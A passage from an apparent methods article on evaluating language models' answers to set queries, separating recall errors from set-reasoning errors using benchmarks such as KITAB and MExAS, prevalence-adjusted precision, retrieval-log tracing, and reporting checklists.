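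In the film club example, K contains the same four films as the wrong answer if the model's errors are in recall, and the correct three if they are in set reasoning.

Some operand sets, such as all titles that end in "a", are impossible to list, but a program can check the last letter of each title on the model's own list of an author's books. If code can't check the condition, the evaluator can ask the model about each item on the first list, although even a low rate of false acceptances can then fill K with wrong items.

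### Does the model use those lists?

The procedure assumes that the facts in the model's separate lists are the ones available to it when it answers directly. But the model may answer without forming those lists. It may have learned "British science-fiction films" as a single set, or it may generate science-fiction films and check where each was made. Also, when asked to list films shot in England, it will stop long before it has named every film it could place there. *Moon* could be missing from that list even though the model gives the right location when asked about the film, and the procedure would then wrongly attribute the omission to a missing fact.

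One check is to ask the model an open question about each condition for every member it missed, such as "Where was *Moon* shot?" If all the answers are right, the model had the facts in some form but may not have retrieved them when it wrote the list. Such an item falls between the two kinds of error and is best counted separately. Open questions are safer than yes-or-no ones because a model that tends to agree would seem to know every fact it was asked about.

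The evaluator can also put the model's own lists in the prompt and ask it to intersect them. If it returns all seven true members from the example, it can combine the lists, and it probably produced its direct answer some other way. If it still drops two, it has made a set-reasoning error, because the prompt contained the facts it needed. Adding a few invented titles to both lists gives a further check. The model can't know these from its training, so it can return them only by using the lists.

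Finally, the evaluator should ask each question several times. If two direct answers to the same question differ by two members, a two-member difference between K and one direct answer may only reflect the same variation. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found that identical requests to a fact-checking system sometimes received different verdicts.

### When an easier test misleads

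An evaluator can test judging separately from searching by giving the model a small sample and checking whether it can sort the members from the rest. But if members are more common in the sample than in the real task, precision will be higher for that reason alone.

In KITAB, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a single title ended in a given letter 80 percent of the time. When it was given the complete list of an author's books, only 31 percent of the titles it returned ended in the right letter. Abdin and colleagues concluded that this condition is easier to check for single titles than for lists. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because half of the single titles met the condition, while only about 11 percent of an author's books do on average.

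Suppose GPT-4 accepts 80 percent of the titles that qualify and 20 percent of those that don't. From 100 titles, it would accept about 9 that qualify and 18 that don't, for a precision of 33 percent. This is almost exactly the observed figure, so GPT-4 may have judged the titles on the list as well as it judged single ones. However, the list did cause omissions, because GPT-4 found 46 percent of the qualifying titles instead of the 80 percent assumed here.

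MExAS, the benchmark for exhaustive searches of closed collections, has a similar control. The agents reached an F1 of about 93 percent when half of the documents were members, but at most 64 percent in the real collections, where only about 5 percent are. Zhang and colleagues present this gap as evidence that searching is much harder than classifying. To see how much of it prevalence can explain, suppose an agent reads every document and always accepts 93 percent of members and 7 percent of non-members:

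| Members per 1,000 documents | Members accepted | Non-members accepted | Precision | Completeness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 35 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 50 | 46.5 | 66.5 | 41% | 93% | 57% |

F1 falls by 36 points even though the agent judges each document exactly as well as before and overlooks none, so the drop is not by itself evidence of a search problem. Zhang and colleagues do note that lower prevalence can explain much of the fall in precision.

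Completeness depends only on the share of members that the agent accepts, so prevalence can't explain why it fell. An agent that accepts 93 percent of members has a completeness of 93 percent whether there are 500 members or 50. In the real collections, completeness fell to 82 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 70 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 63 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. These losses of 12 to 30 points are the evidence that the larger task made the agents miss members.

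Precision in the real collections was 61 to 65 percent, well above the calculated 41 percent. The agents must therefore have wrongly accepted fewer than 7 percent of non-members, perhaps partly because they never looked at many of them.

Two of the benchmark's tasks show why F1 alone can't separate these causes. In HoVer, the agent looks for claims that the accompanying Wikipedia articles don't support. In CaseHOLD, it looks for court decisions that contain a wrong summary of an earlier case. The table gives all scores in percent.

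| Task and agent | Members in the test | Precision | Completeness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| HoVer, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 19.9 | 87.9 | 32.5 |
| CaseHOLD, GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| CaseHOLD, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 94.9 | 24.0 | 37.9 |

F1 fell by about 50 points on both tasks. On HoVer, the agent found as large a share of the members as before but returned many more documents that the benchmark counts as wrong. On CaseHOLD, almost everything it returned was right, but it missed three-quarters of the members.

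A fairer control would use samples with the same prevalence as the collection. A sample of 100 documents would then have only about five members, so the evaluator would need many samples. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the balanced sample, measure the acceptance rates for members and non-members separately, and use them to calculate the expected precision in the full collection. The evaluator would still need to explain the omissions in CaseHOLD, and can check the agent's log for the cause.

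### Following a member through the system

When a system retrieves documents, an evaluator can check its log to see whether a missing member ever reached the model. For each document, Zhang and colleagues collected the five-word sequences that appear in no other document, then counted how many of them appeared in the text that the agent's tools returned. They classed a document as "never shown" if none appeared and "mostly shown" if at least half did.

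On CaseHOLD and two other large tasks, 84 to 98 percent of the members that the two OpenAI agents missed had never been shown to them, so these were recall errors. When an agent was shown most of a document but still missed it, the error more likely came from judging or combining, although text that appears in a log may not have affected the model's decision.

When a model uses sub-agents, the evaluator also has to record which model saw the text. Across Claude Opus 5.5's runs, the tools mostly showed 79 percent of the documents to its smaller sub-agents but only 1 percent to Opus itself. A member of the set can therefore be missing from the answer because a sub-agent misjudged it or because Opus discarded the sub-agent's correct judgment.

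The software around a model may lose or alter the model's correct judgment. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 factual claims from the document store to the final verdict. Checking a claim is similar to answering a membership query, except that the system may also reply "not enough information". They first used small stores in which the right evidence was easy to find. One search returned all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

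The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15 and gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but a program replaced those 18 verdicts because the replies failed its checks. In one case, the model reasoned correctly that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

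More searching would not have corrected any of these 33 errors. The count comes from one 9-billion-parameter model, tested on stores built around the right evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same sets of evidence and saw both kinds of failure again, though they didn't check whether that evidence was complete. When they ran the original model on the full source collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

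Search agents on the open web can also fail because a tool breaks. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates failures such as malformed tool calls, dead links and blocked pages from mistakes in the search itself. Those mistakes include stopping before the agent has enough evidence and ignoring evidence it has retrieved. For a set query, stopping too early is a recall error, while ignoring retrieved evidence is usually a set-reasoning error. A blocked page also causes a recall error, but a better search strategy may not fix it.

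### Other causes to rule out

Supplying all the facts can create a new difficulty if it makes the prompt long. FlenQA, a test of 12,000 true-or-false questions, embeds two key statements in texts of 250 to 3,000 tokens. In *Eureka*, accuracy fell by 7 to 31 percent, depending on the model, as the texts got longer. On the longest texts, GPT-4o was right 96 percent of the time when the two statements came first and 77 percent when they were scattered.

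Reasoning models handle this better. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* gives accuracy on 3,000-token texts as 82.0 percent for Phi-4 and 97.7 percent for Phi-4-reasoning. An evaluator can still test for the effect by first supplying only the facts the query needs and then adding irrelevant text. Errors that appear only in the longer version come from failing to find the facts in the prompt, not from the set operation.

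A complete list also shows the model which answers the benchmark counts as correct, including mistaken ones. KITAB's list for García Márquez contains *One Hundred Years of Solitude* twice, in different spellings, and a "Harvard Diss Romance Set" dated 1942, when he was a teenager. A model is unlikely to name the 1942 item from memory but can copy it from the list. Some of the improvement with the list therefore comes from reproducing the benchmark's errors, as well as from gaining facts the model lacked.

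True members missing from the reference set distort the results in the other direction. Abdin and colleagues searched the web for titles that GPT-4 had named but KITAB did not list. In 5 percent of the queries they checked, at least one such title was by the author. The item-by-item comparison would record such a title as a false fact if it was on both of the model's lists.

Errors in a reference set can distort scores more when true members are rare. For MExAS, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Sol check 1,000 documents that the agents had returned and the benchmark counted as wrong. It classified 58.5 percent of them as correct. The figure was 95 percent for HoVer, where returned documents counted as wrong made up about 12 percent of the collection, compared with 4 percent for the official members. If those classifications are right, the true set for HoVer is almost four times as large as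 the reference set, and Claude Opus 5.5's precision of 19.9 percent on that task is mostly due to errors in the benchmark.

Matching names is harder with three lists to compare. If the model writes "*Alien* (1979)" on one list and "*Alien*" on another, a program with a strict matching rule leaves the film out of K, and the evaluator records a recall error that never happened. A looser rule avoids this but may treat two different films as one and hide a real error. The evaluator should use the same rule for every comparison, match items one to one as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did, and check a sample by hand.

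KITAB has been public since 2023, so a newer model may also have seen it during training and memorized some of its answers. The model's closed-book score would then overstate how well it recalls books in general, and when given the complete list of books, it could repeat a memorized answer without filtering the list. Abdin and colleagues published their collection method so that others can build a new version that covers different book authors.

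Reasoning effort should be the same in every condition. In the GPT-5.1 test, the gap between judging words and listing them almost disappeared when the model could reason, so allowing reasoning in only one condition would confound the comparison. Using the same reasoning setting doesn't guarantee the same effort per document. All the MExAS agents used an "extra-high" reasoning level, but an agent can spend far more time on each document in a collection of 100 than in one of 290,956.

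### What to report

An evaluation that separates the two kinds of error should report:

- precision and completeness from memory, with the model's own lists and with all the facts supplied
- how many true members the model failed to recall, how many it recalled but dropped, and how many cases remain unclear, with the same breakdown for false members
- the prevalence in each test, and the acceptance rates for members and non-members
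- for retrieval and search, the share of missed members whose documents never reached the model
- refusals, tool failures, answers cut off by a length limit, and answers that other software changed
- the source and date of the reference set, and its error rate in a sample checked by hand
- the rule for matching names, the reasoning setting, the token limits, and how much the results vary between runs
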